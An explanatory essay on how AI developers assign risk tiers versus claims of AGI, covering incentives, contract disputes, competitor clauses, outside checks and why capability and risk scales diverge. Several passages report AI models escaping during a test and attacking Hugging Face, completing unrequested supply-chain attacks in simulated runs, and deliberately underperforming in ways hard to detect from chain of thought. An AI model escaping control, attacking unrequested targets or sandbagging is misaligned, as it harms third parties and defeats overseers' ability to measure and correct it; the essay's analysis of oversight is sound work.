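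The second step is also weak because companies choose the thresholds and the level of acceptable risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss standard risk tiers. They favoured quantitative tiers that link dangerous capabilities to expected harm, and systematic qualitative models where numbers aren't available. A regulator could then ask two companies the same question, such as how many deaths each expects its model to cause in a year, even if one had used ten times as much computing power as the other.

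## Who assigns the level, and what they stand to gain

Developers judge for themselves whether their models have reached the thresholds in their safety policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on a risk assessment. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Nobody has the job of judging whether a system is AGI, and the best-known claims come from people whose companies sell AI systems or chips.

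Calling a model AGI can attract customers, investors and staff, and it has little downside because the developers' safety policies attach no duties to it. Putting a model in a high risk tier can delay its release, use up computing power on monitoring and stop customers from using some of its abilities. If developers followed only these incentives, they would announce AGI early and high risk tiers late. Some of their decisions fit this prediction, but several don't.

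### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a reason to dispute it. Under their original partnership, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft would then have lost access to OpenAI's models, as *OpenAI and Microsoft Drop the AGI Clause, Restructure Their Partnership* (2026) explains.

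In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed in 2023 to define AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. This definition protected Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and couldn't expect to reach that figure soon. It was also easier to check than any definition based on intelligence, but profit is a poor measure of ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that did one thing well, and a system that did most jobs better than people might lose money if it was expensive to run or if competitors sold something similar.

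In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, so it still had a reason to want an early verdict. If it paid a share *s* of its yearly revenue *R*, a verdict one year sooner would save it

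*s × R.*

Using invented figures, 20 per cent of $50 billion would be $10 billion. The panel at least stopped OpenAI from saving this money on the basis of its own assessment alone, though neither company appears to have published who would sit on the panel or what test it would use.

The current terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, no longer depend on AGI, and The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

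A little over four months later, Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term that OpenAI could now use without consequence.

The timing fits that view, but OpenAI as a company still did not declare AGI. Claiming AGI may have a small downside, since Siegler also expected such talk to feed the backlash against AI. The new contract has mixed effects on honesty. OpenAI can no longer save money by declaring AGI, but Microsoft has lost its strongest reason to demand proof. As a major shareholder, Microsoft now gains if investors think highly of OpenAI's technology.

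### Anthropic's change of May 14, 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025. Eight days earlier, in version 2.2 of its policy, it had narrowed the part of ASL-3 that protects model weights from theft.

Anthropic expected this standard to require about 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. The standard covers threats such as organized criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. Before version 2.2, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders.

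"Sophisticated" is defined broadly, as any employee who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard therefore no longer requires protection against the employees best placed to steal a model, a change Anthropic called "a minor revision" in its public log.

Anthropic justified the change by pointing to the dangers ASL-3 addresses. For biological weapons, it worried mainly that large numbers of people would get a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak that works on almost any question was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it worried that a model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require the model to leave.

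This reasoning is sound if a thief keeps the model or sells it to one buyer. It is weaker if an employee posts the weights online, because that would give many people an unprotected model. Corporate spies and organized criminals, whom the standard still covers, could also try to bribe an employee it doesn't cover.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company would have failed to meet the old wording. If it had, the policy would have required interim measures that gave equal assurance or, if none were available, tighter restrictions on the model. The timing is therefore what one would expect if incentives alone explained the change. But Anthropic published the change and its reasons before the release, and it was preparing to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 without having shown that the model needed it. A company that wanted only to avoid those requirements could have argued that the model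 was below the threshold.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, though it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its own policy required. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group also claimed OpenAI had broken California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

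The missing safeguards were measures against misalignment, such as ways to catch a model that deceives its operators or hides its abilities. OpenAI answered that a High cyber model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

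Both sides can cite the Preparedness Framework, which has a table listing risks in one column and the safeguards they require in the next. The risk column describes a model with long-range autonomy getting around OpenAI's controls, but the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use and doesn't mention autonomy. The Midas Project's reading seems better because a reader would look in the safeguards column to learn what OpenAI must do.

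OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties differently. It couldn't show that the model had reached High, but it applied the cyber safeguards as a precaution. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy either, but it concluded from substitute tests and expert judgment that the extra safeguards weren't necessary. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule this ability out, because an earlier and weaker model led public tests of autonomous work. This inconsistency is better evidence of self-interest than the High designation, since OpenAI was cautious about the threshold but not about the disputed safeguards.

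Any company has to interpret unclear rules. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer could settle unintended ambiguities, and the company promised to clarify them in the next update. OpenAI published its interpretation only with the model whose release depended on it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on the claim.

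The issue came up again in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI later admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

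That admission doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its policy, because the policy allows protections against misalignment other than monitoring, and the escape happened during a test rather than in large-scale internal use. But it makes OpenAI's narrow reading in February look unwise.

Several experts also told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. The models had found previously unknown flaws and attacked another company without human guidance. But one route to Critical requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that this wording was open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It first designated a model Critical on September 1. That model, Astra, had not taken part in the attack.

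Senate Bill 53 gives developers more reason to use vague wording. The law binds a company to a framework that the company writes itself, so a clear promise carries more legal risk than a vague one, which is easier to defend. Johnston called the law's requirements a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

### Rules that depend on competitors

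All three companies have published policies under which their safeguards may depend on what competitors do.

| Policy | What competitors do | What the developer may or must do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | One releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards in that domain | It must confirm the facts rigorously, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor |
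| Anthropic, 2025 | One passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world | May lower its own safeguards | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All those with comparable highly capable models can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk | Must match them, and delay its own work until it does | It needs strong evidence about the competitors |
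| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others in the field fail to adopt similar protections | May not adopt all the protections it recommends | None specified |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The clause that allows this is stricter than Fortune's description, because a similar model with good safeguards wouldn't trigger it. OpenAI must also share information that supports its claim to be more protective. But its Safety Advisory Group considers competitors' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so competitors' conduct can affect those decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause.

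Anthropic's 2025 policy started with strict requirements that the company could lower if competitors were careless. Williams and Freund point out that the current policy starts with weaker requirements and raises them if competitors are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if the cost is similar or lower, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

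The case for lowering safeguards is that a careful company adds little risk once a careless one has released a dangerous model. That is true only if one model takes the place of the other. Suppose that a competitor's unprotected model creates a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year. If everyone who would misuse a second unprotected model already uses the first, the total stays at about 5 per cent. If the second model creates an equal and independent risk, the total rises to

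*1 − (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 9.8 per cent.*

The risk from a criminal who needs only one good model may be close to the first case. The risk from a model that might escape human control is closer to the second, because one company's escaped model doesn't make another company's model safer. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out lowering safeguards in the second case if the company applies it strictly.

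Under Anthropic's current policy, the company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if the company decides to go ahead largely because its own share of an already high risk is small. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need to approve it.

### Decisions that don't fit

Anthropic applied a higher risk tier to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, though neither company was certain that its models had reached the threshold. These decisions are the clearest evidence against the simple view that developers avoid higher tiers out of self-interest, because a company trying to avoid them could have used the uncertainty as a reason to wait.

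Developers have also accepted delays. In August 2026, OpenAI still had many Astra and cybersecurity projects on hold, according to Axios. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its safety requirements slow its releases.

Some of this caution is less of a burden than it seems. OpenAI expects most new models to need few additional safeguards because it can reuse many existing ones. The first High model in biology required new safeguards, but the fifth may need little more than an updated report. Later precautionary designations in the same domain are therefore weaker evidence that a company is acting against its interests.

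Caution can also be in a company's interest. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have lost customers and faced lawsuits or stricter laws if there had been another escape. The incentive to underrate a model is strongest when the required safeguards are expensive and an accident seems unlikely, and it weakens after an accident.

A more cynical explanation is that developers warn about danger to advertise their models. A model that could break into almost any computer sounds impressive, and customers may assume it is good at ordinary work too. Critics accused OpenAI of this in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and then released it nine months later. If they are right, a high risk tier can bring a developer the same attention as a claim of AGI.

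The charge is hard to refute, because a warning can be sincere and still help sales. It explains announcements better than it explains paused training or blocked requests, which hurt the company whether or not they impress anyone. Limited access may make a product more desirable, but publicity is at most part of the reason for safeguards that also block legitimate security work.

A company can also use its caution to argue for rules that bind its competitors. Anews reported that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common industry standards. Such standards would help OpenAI, but they could also reduce every developer's incentive to skimp on safety.

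These mixed motives are a reason to treat high and low ratings differently. A high rating that requires expensive safeguards is fairly credible, because the company has to fund them. A finding that a model is just below a threshold deserves closer checking, especially if crossing the threshold would stop development.

### Who can check

Several outside bodies can examine what developers do, but none of them assigns a company's risk tier.

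| Check | What it can do | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models, often before release, with the developer's cooperation | Dangerous abilities and safeguards |
| European Commission | Demands information, tests models itself or through experts, and can fine developers | Duties to manage systemic risk |
| California's attorney general | Can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its published framework or misleads the public about it | The developer's own risk rules |
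| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Outside auditors examine developers | Safety practices |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Commits six companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, without legal force | How companies manage risk |

All five concern risk. The European Union uses general capability to decide which developers have duties, but the Commission doesn't rule on whether a model is AGI. The White House accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but it covers company controls and sets up no test for superintelligence. The panel planned by OpenAI and Microsoft would have been a formal outside check on an AGI claim, but it lost its role in their payments when the contract changed.

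The Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The UK institute can't block a release, but its tests can show behaviour that a developer's own tests miss. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked a tempting but forbidden target. The UK institute tested an early version of Astra with the cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack through a software supplier, The Next Web reported. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. The two tests used different tasks, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but OpenAI's result alone would have been too reassuring.

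The companies promise only limited outside review in their policies. OpenAI will have outsiders test a model's abilities if it thinks the model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the company for telling the public little about its security and declining to share security incidents.

Anthropic promises a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't properly assess its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The rules for these reviews are good, but they apply in few cases. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see everything the law allows, and they can disagree with the company in their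 published findings.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic has met the first condition. In November 2026, it said it had reached the research threshold as a company, but judged that its newest model had not. If "highly capable" requires a particular model to cross the threshold, the announcement may not trigger an outside review of Anthropic's report.

In November, OpenAI proposed tying safety duties to general capability, which would make outside checks on that capability more important. OpenAI published its models' scores on perplexity, the main measure it proposed, but the scores come from the company's own code and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from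 methods such as step-by-step reasoning.

Under such a scheme, a developer close to a limit would have reason to make its model look less capable. It could report a worse perplexity figure, or improve the model's reasoning in ways perplexity doesn't measure. OpenAI's proposal left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

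## Why a place on one scale does not fix a place on the other

Tying safety duties to general capability, as OpenAI proposed in November, works well only if a model's general capability is a reliable guide to the harm it could do. General capability is only a partial guide to that harm, because capability ladders and risk tiers serve different purposes.

| | General capability ladder | Risk tier |
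|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Describe progress toward AGI | Decide when a model needs stronger safeguards |
| What testers measure | Performance on many kinds of task, usually compared with people | Ability to cause, or help cause, a particular severe harm |
| How they combine results | The system must reach the level on most tasks, or testers add up the scores | They don't combine domains, so one threshold is enough |
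| Number of steps | Usually five or six | Usually one or two per domain |
| Standard of proof | Evidence that the system has reached the level | Sometimes only that the developer can't rule it out |
| Can the outside world change the result? | Slightly, if the people used for comparison improve | Yes, if attackers, defences or other tools change |
| What follows | Nothing by itself | Safeguards, a review or a halt |

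These are typical features, with some exceptions. OpenAI's five stages, for example, have no published rule for combining results.

A model can leave a risk tier without changing if the world around it changes. One route to Critical in cybersecurity requires a model to break into many hardened systems. If software makers used GPT-6 Astra to find and fix most of the flaws in their software, Astra might no longer be able to do this. Its percentile among human security experts could stay the same, since they would also find the repaired software harder to attack.

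*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a model's abilities an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how capable they are, and how well society has prepared. The paper recommends that companies first decide what likelihood of a given amount of harm they would accept, then use that limit to help set capability thresholds. It still recommends basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable.

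The earlier formula for uplift shows how such a limit would work. Suppose that a company accepts at most 10 extra expected deaths a year from biological attacks, that 20 people try each year, and that each success kills 10,000. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most

*10 ÷ (20 × 10,000) = 1 in 20,000.*

If better vaccines cut the deaths from a successful attack to 1,000, the limit rises to 1 in 2,000. A model that adds a 1 in 5,000 chance is over the old limit but under the new one. OpenAI's fixed comparison with the tools of 2021 removes one source of such changes, but the number of attackers and the quality of defences can still vary.

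Koessler and colleagues also want developers to measure added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. By this reasoning, readers can infer little about expected harm from Anthropic's figure of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 unless they also know how often attackers succeed without the model.

### Two invented systems

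Suppose testers score two systems in five areas by the percentage of skilled adults each system matches or outperforms. Each system's median score stands in for its general level on Google DeepMind's scale. The developer requires cyber safeguards for scores of 80 or higher.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 95 | 45 |
| Mathematics | 95 | 55 |
| Biology | 40 | 30 |
| Cyber | 40 | 97 |
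| Planning | 92 | 35 |
| **Median** | **92** | **45** |
| **General level** | **Expert** | **Emerging** |
| **Cyber safeguards** | **No** | **Yes** |

System A is two levels above System B, but only B needs the safeguards, because the general level depends on the middle of the whole set of scores and the cyber tier depends on a single score.

Either rating can change while the other stays the same. If A's cyber score rose from 40 to 85, its median would still be 92, but it would now need safeguards. If B's cyber score fell from 97 to 60, B would still be Emerging but would no longer need safeguards. If B reached 91 in writing, mathematics and planning, it would become Expert, but its cyber tier would stay the same.

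The result doesn't depend on using the median, which requires a system to reach a level in three of the five areas. Morris and colleagues thought a system should pass a very high share of tasks. If the rule required four of the five areas, A's fourth-best score of 40 and B's of 35 would make both systems Emerging, and still only B would need safeguards.

The example makes the comparison too easy. Developers define their cyber tiers by what a model can do to real targets, and none sets the tier at the 80th percentile. A system could outperform most security professionals on an exam yet fail against a well-defended bank.

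A real attack also needs several skills. B is poor at planning, so it might be dangerous only when a person decides what to attack and in what order. A plans well but is mediocre at hacking, and it might do more damage than its cyber score suggests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that some harmful outcomes don't require broad excellence, and that several moderate abilities can be effective when someone combines them in a suitable workflow. This is a reason to test whole attacks as well as separate skills. A developer that did so might decide that A needs safeguards too.

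The scores in the example are also exact, whereas real developers often can't tell which side of a threshold a model is on. The five scores vary independently, which is unusual. A real model that was better at mathematics than 95 per cent of skilled adults would probably not be below the median in cyber.

### How many steps each scale needs

People who follow progress need a scale with several steps. If the only steps were "AGI" and "not AGI", anyone who thinks GPT-6 Astra isn't AGI would have to place it with the chatbots of 2023. But the steps have to be far enough apart for testers to distinguish them. If a test score could be wrong by 5 points either way, testers can't be confident that a model that scores 72 is above a line at 70.

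A safety policy needs a new risk tier only where the developer should respond differently. Suppose a model scoring below 60 on some measure of danger needs no special protection, a model scoring 60 to 90 needs restricted access, and the developer should stop development if a model scores higher. The policy then needs only two thresholds. A model's score could rise from 10 to 55, perhaps as the model moves up three levels on a scale of progress toward AGI, without requiring the developer to do anything new.

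Older industries set their limits this way. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An approach common in such industries requires operators to keep reducing any risk between the two limits until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The two thresholds therefore separate three responses, and a third threshold would be useful only if it called for a fourth response.

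METR notes that o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, reached the company's old Medium tier because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. That rating was informative, but OpenAI's 2023 rules still allowed it to release a Medium model. Microsoft kept four levels in the policy that METR compares. For weapons, its low level covers a model that offers only public information, and its medium level covers one that gives an existing expert some help with a known threat. Microsoft's scale makes progress easier to follow, but its two lower levels are useful as rules only if Microsoft treats models at those levels differently.

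The same test applies to Mowshowitz's suggestion of a level above Critical. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. GPT-6.2 Sol is also rated Critical, but OpenAI offers it for everyday work. The difference may be justified, for example by how readily each model performs attacks when asked. But if some Critical models always need much tighter access than others, a separate tier would let readers identify them.

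The spacing between levels on a scale can also mislead. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every measure of ability distorts what it is meant to measure. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, two equal steps might raise a model's chance of beating a rival on a mathematics test from 50 to 73 per cent and then to 88 per cent. The equal steps don't show that the model gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time.

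The research group Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and describes the scale as arbitrary. GPT-5 was in the High tier for biology, but that doesn't mean a model at 140 is halfway from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to High, and nothing suggests that the Critical tier begins at 170.

### Does a high tier mean that AGI is near?

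The best argument that a model's place on one scale fixes its place on the other is that general ability drives many dangerous abilities. Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers' various methods draw on the intelligence a model gains from one simpler process, learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers don't mostly build each skill from scratch. If he is right, a model that has become dangerously good at hacking has probably become better at many other tasks.

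Test results support this. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of language models and found that one general component explained about 70 per cent of the variation in chat models' scores on tests of ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used data on 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that, for all 28 pairs of its eight tests, models that did better on one test tended to do better on the other.

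Risk researchers already use the correlation between AI capabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a language model in the role of a cybersecurity expert to estimate how AI might affect cybercrime. The model is instructed to infer from one test task what else an AI could do, "given that capabilities tend to be correlated".

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, where 1 means both tests rank the models in the same order. At that correlation, one test's ranking accounts for only about half of the variation in the other's (0.73 squared is 0.53). For tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68.

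Even these figures may exaggerate how closely the abilities of today's models are linked. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test because the newer ones are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that rankings might vary more from test to test if they included only models from a short period. Comparing GPT-2 with a recent model doesn't show whether the best model at cyber this month is also the best at biology.

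The cause of the correlation matters as well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible causes that would produce similar test results. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer that raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for all of the work.

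Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent explanation. After it removed the general component from the scores, a second pattern remained, in which several Claude models, including Claude Opus 4, were relatively good at carrying out tasks with tools and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. That fits Anthropic's focus on coding. If developers can direct progress in this way, a company can raise a model to a high cyber tier without improving it as much in other areas.

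Epoch AI cautions that highly specialised models can score low on its general index while being very capable in their own field. GPT-6 Cyber may be an example. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity, and it helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux. OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for the previous specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The higher rating is good evidence of progress in hacking, but how much it shows about progress in other fields depends on whether the gain came from the underlying model or from the work done to specialise it, and the rating doesn't separate the two.

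Even if dangerous and general abilities were perfectly correlated, so that a risk threshold always corresponded to the same level of general ability, that level could be far below AGI. For example, if a mediocre model can give novices enough help to build a biological weapon, models will reach the biological threshold early.

A high risk tier is therefore usually only weak evidence that AGI is near, as the calculation for Claude Opus 4 showed. It is stronger evidence when the tier's threshold itself requires broad ability.

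### Does the lack of a high tier mean that AGI is far off?

A system's place on one scale is still evidence of its place on the other. A system that matches skilled adults at most cognitive tasks would probably be good at some biology and computer security, and a copy of it could work without rest. It would be surprising if such a system reached no risk threshold. Developers also tend to designate a model as higher-risk as a precaution, before they have proof. If a company tests its models carefully and still doesn't need to do this, that is fairly strong evidence that the models' dangerous abilities are limited.

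With the probabilities from the Claude Opus 4 example, the absence of a designation would lower the estimated probability that AGI is near from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. This is a larger relative change than the increase a designation would cause, because almost every developer close to AGI would be expected to make one.

But those numbers hold only if the developer looks for dangerous abilities and reports what it finds. A developer without capability thresholds can't announce that a model has reached them. Its silence is equally likely whether AGI is near or far off, so it isn't evidence for either.

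The tests may also miss a capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability, and notes that people often discover unexpected abilities after a system's release. Astra was good at deliberately underperforming when told to, so a low score is weaker evidence that such a model lacks a capability than it was for earlier models.

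System A shows that the inference can fail even with perfect tests. Its median score makes it Expert, but it performs below the median skilled adult in both biology and cyber. A developer might build such a system on purpose, for example by leaving detailed material about pathogens and hacking out of its training data. The system could do most office work very well without reaching a high risk tier in either domain, so someone who tracked AGI only through risk designations would miss it.

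The lack of a designation in one domain is even weaker evidence. The original Astra was below High in self-improvement when Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived. That rating alone couldn't show he was wrong, because his definition of AGI, if he had given one, might not have required the ability to speed up AI research.

### Do safeguards become necessary when AGI arrives?

People who tie safeguards to general ability worry mainly about control. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains Altman and Brockman's argument that even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control if people no longer understand its decisions. If a system outperforms its overseers at almost everything, they may not be able to check its work in any field. A developer that tests only for known dangers could also miss a new one that such a system makes possible.

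Anthropic has taken a small step based on similar reasoning. On November 30, it announced an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the AI frontier. During that period, it won't use the model for research into making later models more capable. The waiting period depends on how the new model compares with existing ones, and applies even if the model hasn't reached a threshold in biology or cyber.

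These are good reasons to add safeguards as general ability increases, but not to wait for AGI before adding them. A rule that applied only from AGI onward would have left Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent without the extra protections their developers gave them in 2025.

A more basic problem with "human level" as a threshold is that an AI's lack of a skill is reassuring only if it would need that skill to cause harm. A system that can't understand a joke, manage a team or recognise a friend's face could still break into a hospital's computers.

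AI can also succeed at a task without copying how humans do it. Chess programs beat the best players largely by searching vast numbers of moves, perhaps while still judging positions less well than a grandmaster. Go programs that beat the best humans in ordinary games had a weakness that moderately strong players could exploit once they knew about it. Trying thousands of ideas might likewise let AI do research with less judgment than a human researcher needs. By the time a system matches people in every skill a dangerous task seems to need, it will probably be far ahead of them in several, and it may already have been able to do the task for some time.

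AGI may not be enough to cause a particular danger, either. A system that did AI research as well as one person, at the same speed and cost, would contribute no more than another employee would. Research would speed up greatly only if the system could run in many copies, work much faster or cost much less. Those advantages affect the risk, but a percentile comparison with skilled adults doesn't measure them.

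The risk of losing control of a system depends on how well it can act without its overseers understanding what it is doing, compared with how well they can monitor it. A system with modest general ability could be dangerous if nobody watches it, and better monitoring could make a more capable one acceptable. OpenAI's proposal partly allows for this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

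The proposal still relies on perplexity to measure how close a model is to the limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one such measure. But the spacing problem is serious here. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a perfect model could achieve, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that as models approach this floor, smaller drops in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability between safety checks.

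Developers would also have to measure directly how well monitoring works. Astra's deliberate failures were much harder to detect from its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and developers couldn't have learned this from perplexity.
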